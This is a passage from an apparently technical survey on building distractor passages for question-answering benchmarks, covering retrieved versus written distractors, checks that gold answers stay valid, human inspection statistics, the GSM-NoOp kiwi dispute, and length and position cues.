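The distractors described so far are single paragraphs. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) used whole reports, manuals and papers. They took 270 questions about 85 documents from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDFs, and added two or four documents on a similar topic. As a control, they added the same number of random documents, drawn from the distractors for other questions.

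They found academic papers through Semantic Scholar and other documents through a web search for PDFs. They kept only web documents whose TF-IDF similarity to the source was roughly 0.30 to 0.85, to exclude unrelated texts and near-copies. All distractors were 10 to 40 pages long. The table gives the median context size and the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct when the documents were converted to plain text.

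| Added documents | Pages | Characters | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 115,943 | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two similar | 84 | 278,316 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Two random | 86 | 250,677 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Four similar | 123 | 382,850 | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Four random | 135 | 362,197 | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

Averaged over the three models, two similar documents lowered scores by 1.1 points more than two random ones, and four similar documents lowered them by 1.7 points more than four random ones. The difference is clearest for GPT-5 mini (p = 0.016 with the two-document and four-document results combined), while Gemini did slightly better with four similar documents than with four random ones. Luo and colleagues ran each test once, and the similar documents contained 6% to 11% more text than the random ones, so the small average difference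 is uncertain.

The selection rules may explain why the effect is so small. A document must share the source's topic and not contain the gold answer, but it doesn't have to contain a rival answer. A second annual report from the same industry might have nothing that fits the question, and then any shortcut in the source would remain. *MUDDLE* measures the effect of similar topics well, but a builder who wants to remove shortcuts would also need to require each document to contain a wrong answer that fits the same cue.

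### When a retrieved document is also correct

A real document can spoil an item because nobody wrote it with the question in mind. Retrieval researchers call a passage a *false negative* if it helps answer the question but the dataset treats it as irrelevant. The effect on a benchmark item depends on what the passage contains.

| Content of the retrieved passage | Gold answer still the only correct one? | Shortcut removed? |
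|---|---|---|
| A rival answer that fits the cue but not the question | Yes | Yes |
| No answer of the right kind | Yes | No |
| The gold answer again | Yes | No, and there may be a new shortcut |
| Another correct answer | No | The item is invalid |

Mavi and colleagues warn about passages that repeat the gold answer. For example, answering who was US president in the year the Second World War began should require two documents, one for the year and one for the president. But a third document might name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president at the start of the war, which would be enough to answer the question.

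The bonobo item shows how a second correct answer could arise. Its gold answer is "pygmy chimpanzee", but the supporting document says the animal was also called, less often, the "dwarf" chimpanzee. A retrieved article on great apes might use only the less common name. A program that rejects documents containing "pygmy chimpanzee" would accept this article as a distractor. "Dwarf chimpanzee" would then be a defensible answer, but exact match would mark it wrong.

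How often an unlabelled passage turns out to be relevant depends heavily on the collection. In MS MARCO, a benchmark of Bing queries with 8.8 million passages, each question has only 1.1 labelled passages on average. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) examined the top search results for 100 of these questions by hand and found that about 70% of the unlabelled passages were correct or highly relevant.

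In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to audit much larger samples. GPT-4o mini first checked each question's supposedly irrelevant passages for false negatives, and GPT-4o then rechecked the questions it had flagged.

| Dataset | Questions | Irrelevant passages per question | Questions with at least one false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 20 | 5.6% |
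| FEVER (claims to check) | 29,096 | 20 | 12.3% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 98.5 | 32.8% |
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 25 | 67.2% |

The percentages come from the paper's table of counts, though its text gives 56% for MS MARCO. The figure for Natural Questions is high partly because each question has almost 100 passages, any of which could be a false negative.

HotpotQA's low rate fits Jiang and Bansal's finding that none of its distractors held all the evidence for a question. They explain that a Wikipedia article about one subject rarely discusses the details of another. The false negatives that Thakur and colleagues found can contain only part of the evidence. One question asks which park contains both the Wild Beast roller coaster and a 20-acre water park. The flagged passage describes the water park, Splash Works, and places it in Canada's Wonderland, the gold answer. It doesn't mention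 the roller coaster, but a reader who looks only for "20 acre water park" finds the gold answer twice.

If false negatives were spread evenly over HotpotQA's 20 passages, any eight passages would include one for about 2% of questions. The risk is probably higher for a builder who selects the most misleading candidates, because a passage that answers the question will also make a model answer. The same problem affects the distracting-effect scores. Amiraz and colleagues exclude passages that contain the gold answer or, according to a second model, imply it. They acknowledge that this misses correct answers absent from the dataset's list, so some of their most "distracting" passages may contain correct answers.

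### Filters that keep useful distractors

Many filters remove passages that score too high for relevance. Qu and colleagues use a *cross-encoder*, a model that reads the question and passage together, and keep only passages that score below 0.1. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes another method, SimANS, which is more likely to select passages moderately similar to the question. These methods work for training search programs. In Qu and colleagues' test, unfiltered passages lowered a standard measure of search quality from 33.3 to 26.0, while filtered ones raised it to 36.4.

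For removing shortcuts, such a filter can discard too much, because it penalizes passages that look highly relevant, as good distractors do. For a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, Qu and colleagues' cross-encoder correctly removed a passage that explains the conversion. The replacement, a passage about computer makers measuring processor speed in megahertz and gigahertz, is safe but offers no rival answer because it contains no conversion.

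A builder should therefore check whether a candidate document answers the question, instead of relying on its relevance score. Luo and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 try to answer each question from a candidate's title and abstract, and rejected the document if the result matched the gold answer. An abstract can't cover everything in a 40-page report, so they also searched the document for the answer's words, skipping short words and small numbers to avoid false matches. People then reviewed 274 items and flagged 42 (15%) for repair. They checked for problems including leaked answers, duplicates and off-topic documents, so the 15% is not a rate of false negatives.

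The two-stage audit by Thakur and colleagues compares each passage with the known supporting ones, which makes it better at finding partial evidence like the Splash Works passage. For HotpotQA, the first stage flagged 11,268 questions and the second confirmed 4,756 of them. The two stages cost about $141 in total. However, the better model in the second stage checks only what the cheaper model in the first stage flags, so it can't catch anything the cheaper model misses.

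### Real and written distractors compared

| | Real documents | Written distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | People wrote them, and their facts usually fit together | Language models write fluently, but substitution rules can produce absurd facts |
| Control over the planted answer | The builder can use only what the collection contains | The builder chooses the answer and the words around it |
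| Cost | Searching is cheap, but checking long documents is not | Rules are cheap and model calls cost little, while AddSent needs eight crowd workers per statement |
| Main risk to validity | The document repeats the gold answer or gives another correct one | The text contradicts the evidence, or its description also fits the right answer |

Amiraz and colleagues found that the real documents their search retrieved were more distracting on average than any one kind of passage written to distract. But those written passages hedged, denied or avoided the wrong answer. They did not test false chains, which state the wrong answer plainly, so their results don't show whether real documents are more distracting than false chains.

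Control matters most when the cue is specific. Wikipedia lists the headquarters of many companies, so a search can easily find a rival for the Tata item. For the Schmeichel item, the collection would need another text that says what the IFFHS voted someone in 1992. If it has none, the builder has to write one. An invented person also carries less risk, because no overlooked document can show that R. Kelly Schmeichel was Kasper's father.

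A sensible order is to search first, using the last step of the question without the bridge entity, and keep only documents that contain a rival answer of the right type. The builder can then write distractors for the items where the search finds no such document.

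## Checking that the original answer is still the only right one

Whether a builder writes a distractor or finds one, somebody has to check that it has not changed the answer. Validity has two parts, which are easier to test separately:

- **The evidence test.** The context still contains everything a reader needs to reach the gold answer.
- **The rival test.** No added passage, alone or combined with the rest of the context, gives the full question another answer.

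An item passes the evidence test if the candidate set Q(C′) contains a, and the rival test if Q(C′) contains no other answer. Adding a document doesn't change the original text, so most failures come from rival answers. Rewriting the passage that holds the answer can also damage the evidence.

### How an edit can fail

The evidence test can fail even if the builder deletes nothing. The Super Bowl paragraph that Jia and Liang used starts with a sentence about the quarterback Peyton Manning, and the next sentence begins "He is also the oldest quarterback". If the distractor about Jeff Dean were inserted between them, "he" would refer to Dean, and the paragraph would no longer support the original answer to a question about the oldest quarterback. AddSent avoids this by adding its sentence at the end of the paragraph.

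Rewriting can remove evidence more directly. In the item about the V&A museum, Levy and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid the question's words, except names, near the answer. If GPT-4 had dropped "Talbot Hughes", a reader could no longer tell which collection arrived in 1913.

The rival test can fail because of a leftover link to the bridge entity. Suppose the text on Peter Schmeichel mentioned "his son Kasper". AddDoc replaces the title of the other supporting document, "Kasper Schmeichel", but a program that searches only for the full title would miss "Kasper". The altered copy would then give R. Kelly Schmeichel a son called Kasper, so the context would contain two men described as Kasper's father, each with a different award.

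A synonym can have the same effect. In one case, AddSent replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". A sentence about the Islamic conquest of a city still answers a question about the Muslim conquest of that city, so the planted answer contradicts the gold one.

Whether a distractor is valid also depends on how the question is worded. If the Schmeichel question had been "What awards did the IFFHS give Danish footballers in 1992?", "World's Best Defender" would be a second correct answer, because the distractor also describes R. Kelly Schmeichel as a Danish former footballer. Comparing the distractor only with the supporting documents would not reveal this problem.

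The most obvious failure is a contradiction between sources. Bhuiya and colleagues give the example of two statements about who appointed the Kellock-Taschereau Commission, one naming Adrian Holloway and the other Lyon Mackenzie.

Contradictions can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) tested a language model on 327 questions with Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy was 32.4% on the original passages, 30.0% with a misleading document about a different subject, and 24.5% with one document that contradicted the answer.

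### Rules that keep the passages apart

The cheapest checks are rules that a program applies while it builds the distractor. Three are common:

- **No shared names.** The new passage contains no form of any name that leads from the question to the gold answer. AddDoc replaces titles for this reason.
- **Text search.** Levy and colleagues' program rejects a distractor that contains the gold answer, and a rewritten passage that no longer contains it word for word.
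- **Mutually exclusive details.** The changed detail rules out the original one, as "away" rules out "home".

These rules do not guarantee that only the original document fits the question. The altered copy of the text on Tata Consultancy Services has a different title, but it still describes an Indian multinational that operates in 46 countries. This causes no problem when the question identifies the company as Sachin Warrier's employer. If the question asked about "the Indian IT company that operates in 46 countries", both documents would fit.

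It is safer to list every condition in the question and name one that the new passage fails. A passage fails a condition if the context rules the condition out or gives no reason to think it holds.

Replacing a name is much less likely to create a contradiction than replacing another kind of word. Bhuiya and colleagues made 547 false chains by replacing a name and 132 by replacing some other word, such as "home" with "playoff". They checked 100 of the name replacements and found no contradictions. They checked all 132 of the others and discarded 13 that had contradictions. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. A new name usually refers to a different thing, while a new adjective may describe the same thing as the old one. Bhuiya and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee against contradictions.

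### Checks by a second model

A language model can look for failures of meaning that a text search misses. Won and colleagues needed misleading documents whose relation to the gold answer they knew, so that they could test whether a system notices them. Their procedure also works as a validity check:

1. A language model turns the question and gold answer into a reference sentence, such as "Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world."
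2. A program searches the new passage for the gold answer.
3. An *entailment model*, which judges whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another, compares the passage with the reference sentence.

The table applies these checks to four possible passages.

| Passage | Contains the gold answer? | Relation to the reference sentence | Usable as a distractor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei 101 is the tallest building in Taiwan | No | Leaves it open | Yes |
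| Taipei 101 is the tallest building in the world | No | Contradicts it | No, the sources conflict |
| Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world | Yes | Contradicts it | No, the sources conflict |
| Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world | Yes | Supports it | No, it repeats the gold answer |

A search for the gold answer would accept the first two passages and reject the other two, so telling the first from the second requires the entailment model.

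A builder should check one distractor at a time. When Won and colleagues gave GPT-4o the supporting document and one other, it classified the relation between them correctly almost every time, but its accuracy dropped considerably when they gave it all five documents of a context.

The builder should join the passages of a false chain into a single text before checking them, because passages that are each compatible with the original answer can contradict it when combined. For example, a paragraph that says where the Lewiston Maineiacs play doesn't conflict with a seating capacity, and neither does a paragraph that gives the capacity of another arena, but together they can support a different answer.

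For multiple-choice questions, the check can use the answer options. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) built MEDQA-TD by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of medical exam questions. In one item, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, which is meant to suggest the wrong option "teardrop cells". Some of the added sentences attribute a medical detail to someone other than the patient, and the rest use a medical term as a joke or metaphor.

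The language model GPT-OSS-120B wrote up to eight sentences for each wrong option. Hong and colleagues then asked it which options each sentence points to, once with the options in the order A to D and once in reverse, to guard against a bias towards whichever option comes first. They rejected a sentence if either reply included the gold answer or named no suitable wrong option.

This check has two weaknesses. The same model wrote and judged the sentences, so it could repeat its own mistakes. It also judged which option a sentence brings to mind, not whether the sentence makes that option correct. In medicine a sentence can do both, because a relative's illness may be real evidence about a patient.

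Hong and colleagues also kept the most damaging candidates. As with retrieved documents, this raises the risk of invalid items, so people should inspect the items that remain after selection rather than the candidates before it.

### Reading a sample by hand

Next, people read finished items and judge whether the gold answer still holds. The table lists the published inspections. Its last column gives the highest share of invalid items compatible with each sample at 95% confidence, and is blank where the inspectors read every item.

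| Edit | Items inspected | Invalid | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddDoc | 50 at random | 0 | 5.8% |
| AddSent | 100 that a model got wrong only after the edit | 1 | 4.7% |
| AddAny | 100 that a model got wrong only after the edit | 0 | 3.0% |
| False chains, name changed | 100 of 547 at random | 0 | 3.0% |
| False chains, other word changed | All 132 | 13 (9.8%) | – |
| ShortcutQA | All 600 | 110 (18.3%) | – |
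| MEDQA-TD | 100 at random | 0 | 3.0% |

The "Muslim" example is the only invalid AddSent item. Jia and Liang also found seven small grammar errors in the sample, but none made the text hard to understand.

ShortcutQA has by far the highest share and is the only set in the table where the editor also rewrote the evidence. Of the 600 edited items, Levy and colleagues kept 247 from SQuAD and 243 from NewsQA. They note that deciding whether an edit changed the meaning is partly subjective.

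A later version of GPT-4 produced only 33 bad items out of 600 (5.5%). Levy and colleagues left these in the updated dataset, so they may account for part of the drop in scores. On the 300 SQuAD questions, the share of GPT-4's replies that contained the gold answer fell from 94.3% to 73.6%. Even if all 33 bad items were among those questions, they could explain at most 11 of the 20.7 percentage points.

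Two PhD students from a medical school's geriatric epidemiology laboratory, who had not helped build the benchmark, independently read 50 MEDQA-TD items of each kind. They judged whether the added sentence changes the correct option and whether a clinician would use that sentence as evidence.

Neither reviewer answered yes to either question for any item. On the question about use as evidence, one reviewer answered "possibly" for one item, and the other did so for that item and three more. Allowing "possibly" as an answer is useful because it marks the items that most need a specialist's opinion. Nine language models lost between 19 and 32 percentage points with these distractors, far more than the 3.0% of items that could still be invalid given the sample.

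### What a clean sample can rule out

Finding no errors in 50 items doesn't show that there are none in the whole set. If a share p of all items is invalid, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, p is 5.8%. If more than 5.8% of AddDoc's items were invalid, a sample of 50 with no invalid items, like the one Jiang and Bansal read, would turn up less than one time in twenty.

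Their one-hop model lost 15.65 points of exact match. Invalid items could account for at most 5.8 of those points, if the model answered all of them correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. At least 9.8 points would still need another explanation.

The formula assumes that the inspectors notice every contradiction. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 11.6%, which is still too low for invalid items alone to explain the whole fall. That would require the inspectors to miss more than 60% of the invalid items.

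A builder can set a tighter limit on the effect of invalid items, with the same amount of reading, by sampling the model's failures, as Jia and Liang did. They sampled items that the BiDAF Ensemble answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. At most 4.7% of such failures probably involve an invalid item. The model's F1 fell by 45.8 points under AddSent, so invalid items probably explain no more than about 2 of those points. Jiang and Bansal sampled items at random, and their sample leaves open the possibility that invalid items explain up to 37% of their model's fall.

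A sample of failures depends on the model that produced them. Before publishing a benchmark, a builder needs a random sample, which describes the benchmark itself. To show that fewer than 1% of items are invalid, the builder would have to read 299 randomly chosen items and find no errors.

### Asking people the edited questions

Inspectors know what they are looking for, so they may accept an item that would confuse an ordinary reader. The most expensive check is to have people answer the edited questions without being told which text is new.

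Jia and Liang gave each question and paragraph to three crowd workers, who copied their answers from the text. They then took the majority answer. The table compares the F1 of these majority answers with the average F1 of the sixteen models.

| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

People lost 3.4 points when the paragraph contained one approved sentence chosen at random, while the models lost about 29. People lost 13.1 points under AddSent, but much of that larger loss arises because AddSent scores each item by the worst answer from up to five versions. People make occasional mistakes on any question, so more versions give them more chances to make one.

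A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. If five groups answered the same unedited question, each group was right 92.6% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all five would be right with probability 0.926⁵, or about 68%. Keeping only the worst answer would then lower the score from 92.6 to about 68, even with no distractor. The actual score of 79.5 is higher, probably because people tend to miss the same hard questions and because some items had fewer than five approved sentences.

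People's wrong answers also suggest that the original answers remained valid. When people were right on the original version but wrong under AddSent, they had taken their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the models. The added sentences misled some people, but that alone does not make an item invalid, since a hasty reader can fall for a fair distractor. AddOneSent is the better measure of whether people can still answer the questions.

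The study that Bhuiya and colleagues ran on their false chains is harder to interpret. Five college-educated participants answered the same 49 questions, each with four or five options. They saw only the relevant sentences from the supporting documents and the distractors, and after each question they reported whether the two sources contradicted each other.

On average, the participants chose the gold answer 70.6% of the time. Combining their votes gave a score of 84.6%, and at least one participant was right on 95.9% of the questions. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the distractors do not affect the gold answers. But 70.6% is low for a test in which the relevant sentences had already been picked out, partly because the scoring counted an answer as wrong whenever the participant reported a contradiction.

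Five questions each drew reports of a contradiction from two of the five participants, and no question drew more. Bhuiya and colleagues reread these five and found a real contradiction in one. The study didn't include the same questions without the distractors, so we can't tell from the scores how much harder the distractors made them. Jia and Liang's study included that comparison, so its result is easier to use.

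### The dispute over the small kiwis

Some edits pass both tests if the tests are read literally, but people could still disagree about what a reasonable reader would answer. A well-known example is GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), a set of arithmetic problems introduced in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It takes word problems from GSM8K, a grade-school benchmark, and adds remarks that look relevant but should not affect the result. These problems have no separate documents, so the distractor is a clause in the problem itself.

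In the main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average", and the solver must find his total. The gold answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table compares accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, which changes only the names and numbers of the original problems, with accuracy on GSM-NoOp. All the models in it are from 2024 or earlier.

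| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. They suggest that the problems in the training data contained only necessary information, so the models learned to use every number.

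The same observation supports a more charitable reading, in which the model misjudged what the question's author meant but its arithmetic and logic may be sound. School problems seldom mention a number for no reason, and "but" usually introduces something that matters. A reader who trusts these conventions might assume that the small kiwis should not be counted.

The gold answer to the kiwi problem is still easy to defend. The small kiwis count toward the total, and nothing in the text suggests that Oliver threw them away. A reader can reach 185 only by assuming something that isn't in the text.

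Other items in the set are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The gold answer is $60, which counts all the loaves and muffins. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. An "if" clause normally affects what a question is asking, so someone could reasonably take this one to be about the food that remains.

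An item about school supplies falls between the two. It gives current prices and asks how much Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct total is $291 because the question asks what he should pay now, although the "assuming" clause again looks like a condition. The model o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that models had simply misread the task as requiring every remark to be used. They put eight solved examples in the prompt. In one version, the examples came from other GSM-NoOp problems, and their solutions ignored the extra remark, which should have corrected that misunderstanding. Llama3-8B did no better with these examples, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. This is good evidence that the misunderstanding doesn't explain those two models' errors, but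 both models are small, and o1-preview may have failed for other reasons.

*DIMSUM* (2025) retested the kiwi problem with an outline of how its statements relate. The outline marked the remark about the small kiwis as background to the statement about Sunday. Every Llama model tested then answered correctly, including the older Llama 2 13B. The models could therefore do the sum once the remark's role was marked. But the outline supplies the judgement that the problem is meant to test, and the result comes from a single example.

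The published statistical criticism concerns a different claim in the paper, that scores fall when only names and numbers change. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued that the paper had used the wrong significance test. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the falls are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions because they think a reader who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names.

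*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect for only eight. It also found that GSM-Symbolic uses larger numbers than the original problems, which partly or fully explains some of the declines. Neither criticism explains away the much larger effect of the added remarks. GPT-4o's average fell by 31.8 points, while its scores on the 50 versions of each set had standard deviations of only 1.9 and 4.5 points.

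Ambiguous wording could explain all of o1-preview's drop in accuracy if about 15 in every 100 problems were like the one about donated bread. To explain all of Phi-3-mini's drop, more than 60 in every 100 would have to be ambiguous, which is hard to believe given how clear the kiwi problem is.

Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores for GSM-NoOp, so the share of ambiguous items is unknown. For GSM-Symbolic, they reviewed ten samples of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. That catches broken problems, but not ones with two defensible answers, because a few models may happen to give the expected one.

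Giving the problems to people with and without the remarks would measure the ambiguity directly. A benchmark builder could also reword the remarks. If the kiwi problem said that five were smaller than average "but he kept them all", the extra number could still mislead a model, but 185 would no longer be a defensible answer.

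## Keeping the edited example close to the original and free of new cues

A valid item can still give a misleading score. Suppose that adding the document on R. Kelly Schmeichel also makes the context longer, moves the text on Peter or brings in a different style of writing. Any of these changes could lower a model's score, so a lower score is not enough to conclude that the model relied on the words "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992". A model can also keep a high score while still using the shortcut, if something marks the new document as fake and the model discards it.

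Length alone can lower scores. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. When they lengthened multiple-choice exam problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Blank space often lowered scores too. On school arithmetic, adding about 7,500 tokens of it lowered GPT-4o's score by 7.0 points, although a Gemini model gained 7.7. These models are old, and a HotpotQA context has only about 1,000 words, so one extra paragraph should matter much less. Length is a bigger concern when the distractors are whole reports.

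The position of the evidence also affects scores. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tests a model that outputs a decision instead of text. With 800 tokens of boilerplate in the input, the model scored 62% when the evidence came first, 42% when it was in the middle and 51% when it came last. The kind of text around the evidence made a larger difference. A second version of the model scored 80% with encyclopedic text, but 44% with the same amount of text in a form similar to the evidence.

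*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that content matters more than length or position. Irrelevant text lowered the model's internal score for the correct answer, but the effect stopped growing at about 50 tokens and was about the same whether the text came before, after or in the middle of the question. This doesn't contradict the encoder result, because that experiment moved the evidence rather than the distractor. A builder should still avoid moving the evidence.

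### What to hold fixed

| Feature | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|
| Question and gold answer | Leave both exactly as they are |
| Number of documents | Remove one original distractor for each new document |
| Passage length | Match the supporting document that the new passage competes with |
| Topic | Write about the same type of person or thing as that supporting document |
| Writing style | Start from the original wording, or imitate it closely |
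| Order | Leave the supporting documents where they are, and put each new document in the place of the one it replaces |

Some methods for making training data break the first rule. *PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) alters the names, places or dates in a supporting passage, but also makes the question more open-ended so that both the original and altered passages seem to answer it. In a benchmark, this would change the question's meaning and could make the planted answer correct.

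Replacing documents keeps their number constant, but it can remove a rival answer. The original Schmeichel context includes a document on the handball player Kasper Hvidt, which gives a reader who looks only for "Kasper" a second person to consider. Replacing that document to weaken another cue would make "Kasper" a stronger one. It is better to replace a distractor that contains no rival answer and then recount the candidates for each cue.

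Keeping the edited example close to the original and free of new cues gets harder as a builder adds more documents. Jiang and Bansal's main test used four altered copies, each with a companion document that hides its new title. These eight documents replaced all the original distractors. A builder who wants to stay close to the original should start with one altered copy and add more only if a cue still leads to a single answer.

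Bhuiya and colleagues report that GPT-4's paragraphs averaged 81.2 words and the original ones 95.95. Replacing two paragraphs therefore shortens the context by about 3%, and replacing four by about 6%, so extra length can't explain the lower scores. But the average difference of about 15 words could still help a model recognize the new paragraphs.

Other researchers fix the length in advance. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) describes distractors of about 100 to 150 tokens each, whatever their difficulty. *NanoKnow* (2026) uses a random 200-word extract from each distractor document, the same length as the passages with the answer. Choosing the extract at random is risky for removing shortcuts because it may leave out the rival answer. Selecting an extract that contains the rival answer is safer.

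*NanoKnow* also compares three positions for the answer passage, but it uses two distractors when the passage is in the middle and one when it is at either end. A difference between the middle and the ends could therefore come from the extra distractor. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) has a cleaner design, padding every record to the same length and placing the evidence equally often at the beginning, middle and end. All three models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, lost the most accuracy when the distractors had the same format as the evidence.

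Given that result, a distractor in the same style as the evidence may lower scores partly because similar text is harder to search through. But a distractor in a different style would be easier to recognize, and so worse for removing a shortcut.

### How a distractor can give itself away

AddDoc's new titles are one such giveaway. In the item about Sachin Warrier's employer, the name "Tata Consultancy Services" appears in both the document on Warrier and the one on the company, while the altered copy's title, "Valencia Street Circuit", would normally appear only in that copy. A model trained on many such items could learn to ignore any document whose title no other document mentions.

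Jiang and Bansal prevent this with *title balancing*. For each altered copy, they add to the context a real document that contains the copy's title. Both names then appear in more than one document. The remaining difference is that only Tata appears in the text on Warrier, and the question is meant to test whether a model notices this.

Jiang and Bansal found no sign that their models used the title cue. Models trained without title balancing did equally well on title-balanced test items, which lack the cue. They kept the balancing anyway, in case later models learned to use the cue. This was sensible, since their result covers only the small networks they trained.

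AddDoc's copies have titles that don't suit their subjects, such as a racetrack's name for a software company. This mismatch could give them away, and balancing doesn't fix it. The real document and its copies are also nearly identical, which shows a reader which documents matter. This cue is less serious because it doesn't show which of them is real.

The style of a distractor written by a language model can be a cue. GPT-4 described the Maple Leaf Arena as "known for its state-of-the-art facilities and spacious seating" and gave its capacity as "an impressive number of 4,500 spectators". The real text describes the Androscoggin Bank Colisée as a "4,000-capacity (3,677 seated) multi-purpose arena". A reader who notices that the fake paragraphs sound like advertisements can choose the right arena without knowing where the Maineiacs played.

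Models do pick up such habits from training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's technical report on a language model, describes adding machine-written questions and answers to the training text. Answers about someone's age usually included an unrequested date of birth, and the trained model also added them. After an example that gave the year of Pushkin's birth, it answered questions about the ages of dead writers with their birth years. Yandex then rewrote the training text in more varied styles, and the problem disappeared in the cases it tested. A benchmark builder could likewise use several prompts or several models to write the distractors.

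### Position as a cue

A model that sees each item once, without training on similar items, has little chance to learn a builder's habits. A good way to find out whether a habit works as a cue is therefore to train a model on edited examples and then change one habit at a time.

Jia and Liang trained the reading system BiDAF on the original SQuAD examples plus versions with AddSent sentences that no crowd worker had corrected. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on the original questions fell only from 75.8 to 75.1. They then tested it on *AddSentMod*, which puts the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different planted answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, up from 34.3 before retraining. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence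 and reject the usual planted answers.

AddSentMod changes both the position of the distractor sentence and the set of planted answers. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested the two changes separately on a stronger version of BiDAF. They also built *AddSentDiverse*, which inserts the distractor at a random position and draws each planted answer from other SQuAD answers of the same type. The edited examples made up 20% of the training data. Scores are F1.

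| Test set | Trained on SQuAD alone | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent, sentence last | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Sentence first | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Sentence at a random place | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod, sentence first and new planted answers | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

Moving the sentence to the front lowered the score of the model trained with AddSent by 27.6 points, and also changing the planted answers lowered it by another 5.1, so position was the stronger cue. The model trained with AddSentDiverse scored between 76 and 77.5 on all four edited sets.

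A simple example shows why a fixed position is so informative. Suppose a paragraph has five sentences, each equally likely to hold the answer. The table gives each sentence's chance of holding the answer after the builder adds a sixth.

| Place of the added sentence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Always last | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
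| Random | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Wang and Bansal found the same pattern in the real SQuAD data. They counted the position of the answer's sentence from the front and from the back of each paragraph. Inserting distractors at random positions left both distributions almost unchanged. Adding every distractor at the end strongly distorted the distribution counted from the back, because the answer was then never in the last sentence.

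Placing the distractor at some other fixed position doesn't solve the problem, because a model can count from either end. Let X be the distractor's position in the training examples counted from the front, and Y its position counted from the back. For sentence a in a paragraph of n sentences, Wang and Bansal estimate how strongly the model will suspect it as

P(X = a) + P(Y = n − a)

Ideally, this is the same for every sentence. To test the idea, they trained one model with the distractor always as the third sentence and another with it always as the sixth. The sixth sentence is often near the end of a SQuAD paragraph, so they predicted that the second model would do much better when the test distractor came last.

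| Place during training | F1, distractor last | F1, distractor first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Third | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Sixth | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

The prediction was right, and random placement gave the best average. Random placement has no downside for separate documents, but within a single paragraph, a builder should exclude places where the new sentence would separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

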